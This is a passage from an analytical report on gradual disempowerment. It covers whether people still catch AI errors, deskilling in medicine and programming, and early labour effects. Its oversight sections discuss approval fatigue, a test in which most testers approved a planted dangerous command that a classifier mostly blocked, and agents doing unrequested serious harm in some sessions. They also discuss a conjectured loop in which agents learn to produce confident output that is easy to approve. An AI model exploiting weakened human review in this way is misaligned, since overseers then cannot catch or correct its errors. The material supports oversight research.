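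Firms can have a sound reason to copy each other's use of AI. Banerjee and Singh point out that developers can spread the cost of training an AI system over more customers as more organizations use it. If developers pass on the savings, each adopter makes AI cheaper for the next, and a whole industry could adopt it in a cascade even if no firm acts out of fear.

Imitation and investor enthusiasm explain the evidence up to early 2026 better than a real competitive penalty for not adopting AI, since many firms adopted it but few reported gains. Both influences can fade. Duolingo stopped grading employees on AI use after about a year, and by April 2026 Munis was describing Meta's internal ranking of the heaviest AI users as over. At the same time, however, the marketing software company Omnisend was introducing raises of 2% to 4% for outstanding AI users.

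A passing fashion for automation can still have permanent effects. Even if competition does not punish firms for holding back, firms that mistakenly believe it does could give up skills they later need, making automation hard to reverse.

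## Whether people still check what AI does

A company can require a person to approve everything an AI system produces and still let most of its errors through. A hospital where a doctor signs every AI-drafted note has formal oversight, but its effectiveness depends on how many of the wrong notes the doctor would refuse to sign. If the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is right, many organizations will keep requiring approval even after reviewers have stopped catching many errors.

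Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect someone using a tool for the first time, because a fluent answer looks correct. Approval fatigue builds up with repetition. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. A programmer who has approved 60 harmless commands in a morning has little reason to expect a harmful one, and may approve the next before reading it.

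Approval fatigue should go away with rest, and automation bias may lessen as people experience a tool's errors, so neither would by itself make delegation hard to reverse. It is more serious if a reviewer loses the ability to recognize mistakes, because neither rest nor a warning would restore that ability.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Programming agents leave records of what their users approve. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could turn these requests off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for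 people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from a user's message until Claude stops working.

Anthropic's researchers think that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent run, watching it and stepping in. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one in advance. On this reading, people still supervise Claude but spend less effort on harmless steps.

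The same figures are also consistent with a decline in attention. Experienced users may give Claude harder tasks, which need more human input, so interruptions could rise even if people watched each task less closely. Some of the increase in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting, since manual approval was the default. The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

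Interruptions are also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. If these proportions are the same at every level of experience, corrections and added context rose with experience from about 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical of the increase, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. Anthropic did not count the errors that users missed, so the share they caught could have risen or fallen.

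Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This fits the prediction that oversight weakens as AI work becomes more complex. The true figures may be lower, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But customers may review the finished work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, so people could have corrected most mistakes if they noticed them.

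Some of the decline in human intervention looks reasonable, because people have less to correct when a tool makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude Code also pauses for clarification, and on complex tasks it does this more often than users interrupt it. These pauses help only when Claude detects its own uncertainty, so they don't catch the mistakes it makes confidently.

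Handing more work to AI is not necessarily careless. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people usually decided what to do and Claude usually decided how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work from Claude per instruction, and their sessions succeeded more often.

### A test with dangerous commands

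Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not show whether they read the requests, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if that share of the commands were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to refuse when a decision seems worth their attention.

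To find out whether people would notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. In each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic also tried the same commands on auto mode, in which an AI classifier, rather than the user, screens each action. The figures in the table are calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

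| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone blocked 937 of the commands (89%). Requiring approval from both auto mode and a person would have stopped only six more.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product, which gave it a motive to show that human review was weak. Even if people were three times as careful in real work, they would still miss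 more than half of such commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because flagged sessions are unusual and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. About 48% of active users of the command-line version had a rule letting Claude run essentially any command without asking.

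On August 14, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans. This is one of the small replacements of human judgment that the gradual disempowerment hypothesis describes, and on Anthropic's evidence it made the work safer. Users can easily return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut, but it is less certain that they would then review commands well. Claude Code also goes back to asking for approval after auto mode's classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. At that point, people with little recent practice at reviewing commands have to judge some of the most suspicious ones.

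### Code that passes its tests

In many companies, a colleague reviews each proposed change to a program before it takes effect. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who use auto mode complete about 25% more of these changes. If reviewers spend the same total time as before, each change gets 20% less time. Anthropic did not report how many errors reviewers caught before and after the increase, so its figures don't show how the increase affected oversight.

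*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a laboratory study of how well people review AI-written code. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it visibly failed the supplied tests. In the other two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

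One task required a program to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A person could catch this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

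| What participants did | Tasks (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that would reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the two remaining defects without a targeted check. They rarely skipped checking, but many checked the wrong thing. An employer who counted reviews would conclude that oversight was working in over 90% of these tasks. Asking participants how confident they were would not have helped much, because they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

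Programming skill seemed to matter more than experience with agents. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than people who rarely did. If relying on agents makes programmers less skilled, it will probably also make them worse at overseeing agents.

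People also got better at checking when they had a reason to. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after learning how their first-round solutions had done. They recognized the defect more often in the second round, although they did not check more often. Practice with this kind of task may explain part of the improvement.

Alertness may fade quickly, however. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

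### Choosing when to check

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users (eight students and four working professionals). The users said they checked AI output less carefully when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the tool had done well before. One said they would not use AI output directly for high-priority work. Some relaxed their checks deliberately, while others realised only afterwards that they had done so, including one whose AI had cited an article that did not exist.

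This selective checking saves effort on work that is easy to redo, and it is sensible if people can tell which outputs need attention. But the confidence ratings in the experiment suggest that they often cannot, at least when nothing visibly goes wrong.

Chiatti and colleagues asked 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, how they would prefer to supervise AI. Each participant watched seven short videos and answered a question about each one. They then inspected an answer that the researchers presented as AI-generated, and said how they would use the system for a similar task in future. They chose to use the system and verify the result in 58.7% of cases, to do without it in 29.1%, and to delegate fully in 12.2%. In 172 of the 217 cases where they reported high trust, they still chose to verify the result or do without the system.

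The odds that participants chose a higher level of delegation rose by about 22% with each task, even after adjusting for trust. Over seven tasks, the odds rose to roughly 3.3 times their starting level, though the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a ninefold one. Participants may have become tired, learned the task or grown more comfortable with AI. Their preference for verification is also weak evidence of effective oversight, because they did not have to do the verifying. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did verify, and they still left 61% of silent defects in place.

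### From doing the work to supervising it

Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a lawyer or an insurance assessor may need as much expertise to check an answer as to produce it. In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) describe how more than 20 companies used generative AI in health care and life sciences, retail, finance, insurance and real estate, and manufacturing. According to MIT Sloan, their working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025.

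Where companies introduced AI, employees increasingly supervised work they used to do themselves. The investment firm MFS, for example, used to collect contributions from experts across the company to answer potential clients' questions. It planned to have AI draft the answers from approved material and have staff correct and improve them. An insurer planned a similar change for its field staff, who would review a summary of the relevant rules instead of searching for them.

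Armstrong and Shah found no consistent change in the skills that workers needed. Some companies wanted AI to help novices work as if they had more experience. Other uses required reviewers of the output to have at least as much expertise as before. Employers and software designers had a lot of choice about which skills were needed, which suggests that AI does not push every company toward weaker oversight.

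Some companies also found ways to rely less on people staying vigilant. One used a language model to sort customers' questions but had older software send a fixed answer to each type, because nobody could predict exactly what the model would write. In auditing, AI can extend human oversight by letting auditors search all of a client's records for anomalies, when they used to examine only a sample.

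These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that controlling AI will become a larger part of people's jobs. They do not contradict Kulveit and colleagues, who expect this control to become less effective, because Armstrong and Shah did not measure how many errors the new supervisors caught. The companies also began discussing agents only near the end of the research, so most of the evidence concerns people who review a draft or an answer, which is easier than following an agent through dozens of steps.

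### Whether overseeing AI makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, which is that the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is to take over when it fails. Only some steps in the paper's argument rest on evidence about AI agents.

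| Step in the argument | Main evidence | Evidence from agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents produce more than people can follow, and people begin to approve by habit | Developers' own accounts, and AI companies' descriptions of approval fatigue | Yes |
| Overseers use unreliable shortcuts | A study of experienced developers supervising coding agents | Yes |
| Overseers lose skill and critical judgment | Research on earlier automation and other AI tools, including essay writing with a chatbot | Mostly not |
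| Agents trained on careless approvals become harder to oversee | Reasoning from known problems with training on user feedback | No, this is a conjecture |

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu conducted the study of developers, and one of the three also co-wrote the position paper. The developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their silent defects so that code containing them would pass its tests and still be wrong.

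The evidence that agents make their overseers less skilled is more limited. In the essay study, people who wrote with a language model had weaker brain connectivity while they used it. But they were not supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during a task does not establish a lasting loss of skill.

People may also lose skill because they have stopped doing the work, whether or not they supervise it. To show that oversight itself causes the loss, researchers would need to compare people who supervise agents closely with people who accept the results without looking. Close supervision might even preserve some skill, because the supervisor still has to think about the work.

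The last step in the argument is a feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves work quickly, and a developer then uses such approvals as evidence of success when training the next version of the AI. That version learns to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve, so the next reviewer looks even less closely. *Who's in Charge?* provides evidence for one part of this loop, reporting that chatbot users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or lead them to act against their values. Mitchell and colleagues present the whole loop as a possibility but do not show that it has happened with agents.

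Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as they happen. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. However, participants improved between rounds in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which is some evidence that people can adapt, at least within one session and with feedback that real overseers may not get.

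Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem, and Anthropic's test partly supports it. Auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, however long the session. But recognizing a destructive command, such as one that deletes a database, is a narrow task, and a classifier that does this does not check whether an agent's sales forecast is any good. Mitchell and colleagues accept that tools help, but doubt that they can cure fatigue or make up for missing expertise.

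Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the agent's. Like Krueger, they suggest planting errors. Breaks would help if reviewers are tired, and practice would help if they have lost skill. An employer could tell which is the problem by retesting the same reviewers after a rest. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

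### How common the problem is

*Who's in Charge?* measures how often problems appear in general AI use, not specifically at work. Two researchers who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" and two researchers at Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations on the consumer version of Claude. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Signs of severe user vulnerability, which makes disempowerment more likely but is not itself disempowerment, appeared in about one in 300.

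The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal subjects, such as relationships and health, and less common in technical ones, so these rates cannot be used as estimates for workplaces. They also mostly describe what a conversation could lead to, because the researchers usually could not see what users did next.

The study's definition of disempowerment leaves out most loss of skill, but it might cover reviewers who can no longer recognize wrong outputs, since they would have false beliefs about the work. *Who's in Charge?* also adds an intermediate stage to the gradual disempowerment argument, in which people compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams win business even though their output does not reflect the values of the people in them, human influence could weaken while people are still formally in charge.

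*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) focuses on workplaces, but a language model wrote most of its material. The researchers had the model generate 8,356 risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks, and added 233 recorded incidents and failures. The loss of workers' skills and ability to oversee AI accounts for 21.3% of scenarios. That is a share of imagined risks, so it doesn't show how often real incidents involve such a loss. The model's instructions also described overreliance on agents as a possible risk, which probably made it write about overreliance more often.

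The scenarios are still useful as a list of problems to look for. Forty-five workers rated a sample of scenarios from their own occupations, giving them an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5. Most scenarios about lost skills involved AI that assists a worker rather than replacing one. If that is also true of real workplaces, keeping a person involved would not be enough to preserve the ability to oversee AI.

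### Following the same overseers

None of these studies both followed the same overseers for months and planted errors in their work. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per tester, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted two silent defects per person in a single session. The February study of Claude Code covers months of use, but it had no known errors with which to measure how many its users caught. The evidence that people check less carefully as a session goes on is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they become worse at checking over the years.

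A company could test whether its reviewers are tired or losing skill by recording how many planted errors they catch each morning and afternoon. If the morning figure stayed the same from month to month and only the afternoon figure was lower, shorter shifts would restore much of the lost oversight. If the morning figure also declined over the months, even when reviewers were trying hard, they would be losing the ability to do the job.

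## Loss of skills and institutional knowledge

Relying on AI can make experts worse at work they used to do well, keep beginners from learning it, and leave an organization without knowledge it once had. These losses have different remedies. An expert who is out of practice can practice again. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this remedy straightforward in principle and notes that the loss is easy to see because earlier assessments showed that the person was competent. A beginner who never learned the skill has no earlier assessment for comparison and usually needs a teacher. An organization may not know what knowledge it has lost, and may first need to find people who can teach it.

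How long a loss lasts matters more than its initial size, because only a loss that is slow or impossible to repair would be evidence of a ratchet.

### Endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. It recognizes images and is not a language model.

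The centers switched the tool on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before the tool arrived with the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

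The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, and the data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

However, other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The two centers with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if those starting rates had been unusually high by chance. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

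The results with AI are another reason for doubt. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points. In Poland, however, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Their own performance may have dropped too far for the AI to make up the difference, as Budzyń and colleagues interpret it. But a change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI, even if the doctors had lost no skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

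If AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, because the doctors did only about a fifth fewer unaided colonoscopies than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. Attention should be easier to restore than skill, but the study did not measure recovery because it ended while the doctors were still using AI on other days.

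### Results from Japan and Norway

A Japanese study with a similar arrangement found no decline. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a center that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for unrelated reasons, which could hide a small loss but would be less likely to hide a drop as large and sudden as the Polish one.

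*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Neither of the two studies above took AI away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
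|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study.

For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. That range excludes a lasting loss as large as the 31% fall in odds estimated in the Polish study. But the Norwegian measure, unlike the Polish one, ignores polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, and the growths the Polish doctors missed may have been small, since they found about as many advanced adenomas as before. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have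 relied on it much.

Nobody tested the doctors without AI during the middle period, so the trial cannot show whether their skill fell and then returned. The last figure is also an average over about 174 colonoscopies per experienced doctor, so a doctor who missed more polyps in the first 20 and then recovered would look almost the same as one who had lost no skill. Comparing early and late colonoscopies in the last period could distinguish the two. Either result would fit ordinary diffusion, because the doctors could stop using the tool without lasting harm to their work.

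### Experts who use language models

Evidence about language models and experienced workers is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on how AI is changing the role of human judgment, describes the evidence in software engineering as industry data and people's own reports. In medicine, Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it, but these scores measure only the model's usefulness, not whether using it affected the doctors' later work.

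*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users through three rounds of questions. Their confidence in solving difficult problems alone fell from 90.0% to 72.7%, and in checking answers to such problems from 85.7% to 68.1%. The paper describes this as erosion of skill, but the figures measure confidence, and people who have watched a capable model at work may have become more realistic about their own limits.

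Interviews can reveal changes that don't show up in ordinary performance figures. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of 42 cancer specialists and hospital administrators after their hospital system introduced AI for planning radiation treatment. The AI predicted radiation doses and was not a chatbot either. Planning became 15% faster, but after a few months one specialist said "My intuition is rusting" and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

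Ehsan and colleagues conclude that manual skills had atrophied. Their evidence comes from interviews, workshops and sessions in which specialists thought aloud as they worked. It is good evidence that experienced specialists noticed a change and worried about it, but it cannot show how much worse their unaided plans would have been or how soon practice would have improved them. A specialist who approves a plan too quickly may also have lapsed in attention but still be able to plan the treatment well.

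### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Researchers have run better-controlled experiments on people who are practicing or learning. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and both groups tried three more problems.

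The chatbot group did better on the first 12 problems and worse on the last three. The later experiments had the same structure, first with fractions again and then with reading comprehension. Effect size here is the gap between the groups divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Experiment | People analyzed (AI / no AI) | Final problems solved after AI | Final problems solved by the group without AI | Effect size |
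|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 185 / 120 | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 308 / 277 | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Reading | 85 / 83 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |

The first result probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues left out people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with the chatbot could solve three without knowing any fractions. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a short test taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

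People who had used AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. In the reading experiment the figures were 8% and 1%. The difference in the second fraction experiment was too small to be clear. Participants lost no money by skipping, because pay did not depend on correct answers, so people with a job to finish might persist longer.

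People's scores seemed to depend on how they used the chatbot. In the second experiment, the 61% who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same share as the group without AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so something else about them may explain the difference.

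Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment at the level of individual thinking. They suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, so each use of AI makes the next more tempting. If the effect lasted, reliance on AI would grow a little with each use. But the participants took the final test immediately, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

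The gap may have arisen because the group without AI had just had useful practice and the chatbot group had become less willing to try. This is more plausible than forgetting, which is unlikely because the sessions took about 15 minutes, and Frigerio and colleagues assume that unused skills take weeks or months to fade by half. A little more practice might have closed the gap, but the experiments stopped after three problems.

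### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a task closer to real work. In their January 2026 trial, run at Anthropic, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

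The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower, out of 27, than those without it, an effect size of 0.74. They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. However, all 26 of them finished, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

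| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
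| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Two of the people who learned most let the assistant write their code and then studied the result. However, these groups are tiny, and more curious or capable programmers may have chosen to ask for explanations.

The largest gap between programmers who used AI and those who didn't was on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors). Those without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them. People who oversee an AI programmer also need to be good at debugging, so a company that trains junior programmers with AI may produce weaker reviewers.

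The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial does not show whether the AI group would have caught up later. A programmer who has to repair the code the following week might learn the library then, but the gap could last if AI makes that repair too.

Unaided performance is hard to measure when participants use AI against instructions. In Shen and Tamkin's first early trial, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the second, despite stricter instructions. For the main trial, they switched recruitment platforms and recorded participants' screens. Liu and colleagues also asked people not to use outside help. If some used it anyway, the true gaps could be larger or smaller than the published ones, depending on which group did so more.

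### Whether learning with AI has to be worse

Harm to learning can depend on how the AI tool is designed. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of dependence on AI, describes a trial by Bastani and others in which high school students who practiced mathematics with GPT-4 later scored 17% lower on exams taken without it. According to the paper, a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss. Liu and colleagues more cautiously report that the tutor partly reduced the harm.

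*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports a randomized study in which access to an AI assistant did not significantly reduce later unaided performance. Feedback that encouraged learners to reflect on their own thinking led them to request fewer complete answers and do better without AI. A reward did not change how often they requested complete answers or how well they did without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people who put more effort into solving puzzles themselves improved more. The number of times they asked AI for help made no difference once the analysis accounted for that effort and their initial ability.

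Results from outside the laboratory also differ between groups. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. This may be because ambitious programmers use AI to practice more effectively, while others use it to avoid practicing. The elite contests may also select people who learned well, whatever tools they used.

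*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of colonoscopy quality than conventionally trained doctors. The study included only six doctors, so differences in ability could easily explain the result. The less experienced doctors in Norway found more polyps while they had AI, but their improvement did not clearly last.

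These results make a ratchet less likely where schools and employers choose tools that leave learners some of the work. Liu and colleagues doubt that such tools will be enough, because a learner can always ask another chatbot for the answer. An employer that expects AI to do the job in a few years also has less reason to pay for slower learning. Declining to pay for that reason would be anticipatory disinvestment, and hiring fewer juniors would have a similar effect.

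### When an organization forgets

An organization can lose knowledge even if none of its employees get worse at their jobs. Suppose 40 engineers know why their company built its payment system the way it did, a tenth of them leave each year, and newcomers learn the reasons only by working beside them. When the company hands routine maintenance to AI, this teaching stops. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that each remaining engineer can train one newcomer every two years and that nobody else leaves.

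| Years without teaching | Engineers who still know | Time needed to get back to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 2 years |
| 5 | 24 | 2 years |
| 10 | 14 | 4 years |

If the last of these engineers leaves, nobody remains to teach the others. The company would have to hire former employees, as Ford did when it brought back veteran engineers, or work out the reasons again from the code. Going back would therefore get harder over many years, whereas the loss of an individual skill levels off within months in the models of skill loss. Three years after the teaching stopped, almost three quarters of the engineers would still be there, so data from 2023 to 2026 could look reassuring even if the company was heading for a serious loss of knowledge.

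The cancer specialists' comments reported by Ehsan and colleagues suggest how a hospital system might begin to lose institutional knowledge, but they are anecdotes and do not measure that knowledge. Companies and researchers could track several possible signs of such a loss, though each could also have a harmless cause.

| Observation | How it could mean lost knowledge | How it could be harmless |
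|---|---|---|
| More experienced staff leave | They take unwritten knowledge with them | They have already taught their successors |
| Juniors ask senior colleagues fewer questions | They no longer learn how experts think | AI answers the routine questions, and mentors discuss harder ones |
| Employees write more documentation with AI | Nobody has checked it or understands it | Useful knowledge is on paper for the first time |
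| People post less on public question-and-answer sites | Fewer new solutions become public | The missing questions already had good answers |

A company would therefore need to do more than count conversations or documents. It could ask a team to explain an old decision or repair an unfamiliar fault, first with the company's documents but no AI, and then with help from a veteran. If the team succeeded only with the veteran, the documents had not preserved the knowledge. Repeating the exercise after several months of mentoring would show whether the team could recover it.

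AI can also spread knowledge through an organization. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Brynjolfsson and others in which an AI assistant helped call center workers resolve 15% more issues on average. Less experienced or less skilled people tended to benefit most across several kinds of work, including call centers, consulting and writing. A novice who gets good, timely advice can do work that once required a more experienced colleague.

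However, the novice may not retain the knowledge. Wiles and others, who compared AI to an exoskeleton, found that consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI but not without it afterward. An organization whose novices work this way can do more while it has the tool, but it may have no more expertise than before if it loses the tool.

Written records could reduce this dependence. At the cancer specialists' hospital system, Ehsan and colleagues added a feature to the planning software that showed who had made each decision, when and why. Clinicians could then see earlier reasoning that the AI's prediction alone did not show. To make people comfortable using the feature, the researchers hid the logs from managers and kept them separate from performance ratings. They report that it helped with overreliance, though a record of past reasoning does not by itself maintain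 people's skills.

Records also need experts to keep adding to them. The investment firm MFS planned to have AI draft its answers from approved material, which preserves what the firm's experts knew when they wrote it. If MFS stops asking those experts, it may have a good record that nobody there can add to.

AI might make lost knowledge easier to recover by explaining old code or helping newcomers practice, and faster relearning raises the return threshold in Lambiotte's model. A company could use AI this way to rebuild its expertise while the tool was still available, but rebuilding would be harder if it started only after a ban or a steep price rise had taken the tool away.

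## Jobs, entry-level hiring and labor's share of income

An organization that wants to take work back from AI needs people who can do the work or learn it, and whether it will find them depends partly on what is happening to jobs now. Kulveit and colleagues predict a smaller role for labor, which could mean fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, less investment in beginners, or a smaller share of national income for workers. Each of these can happen without the others. A firm could keep its whole staff but stop hiring graduates, and profits could grow faster than wages without anyone losing a job.

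### Young workers in US payroll data

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks full-time workers at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million people a month. The three Stanford researchers published their first results in August 2025 and a revised version a year later.

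They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Their main measure uses GPT-4's ratings of how easily a language model could automate each task in an occupation, so it reflects what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. They also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do.

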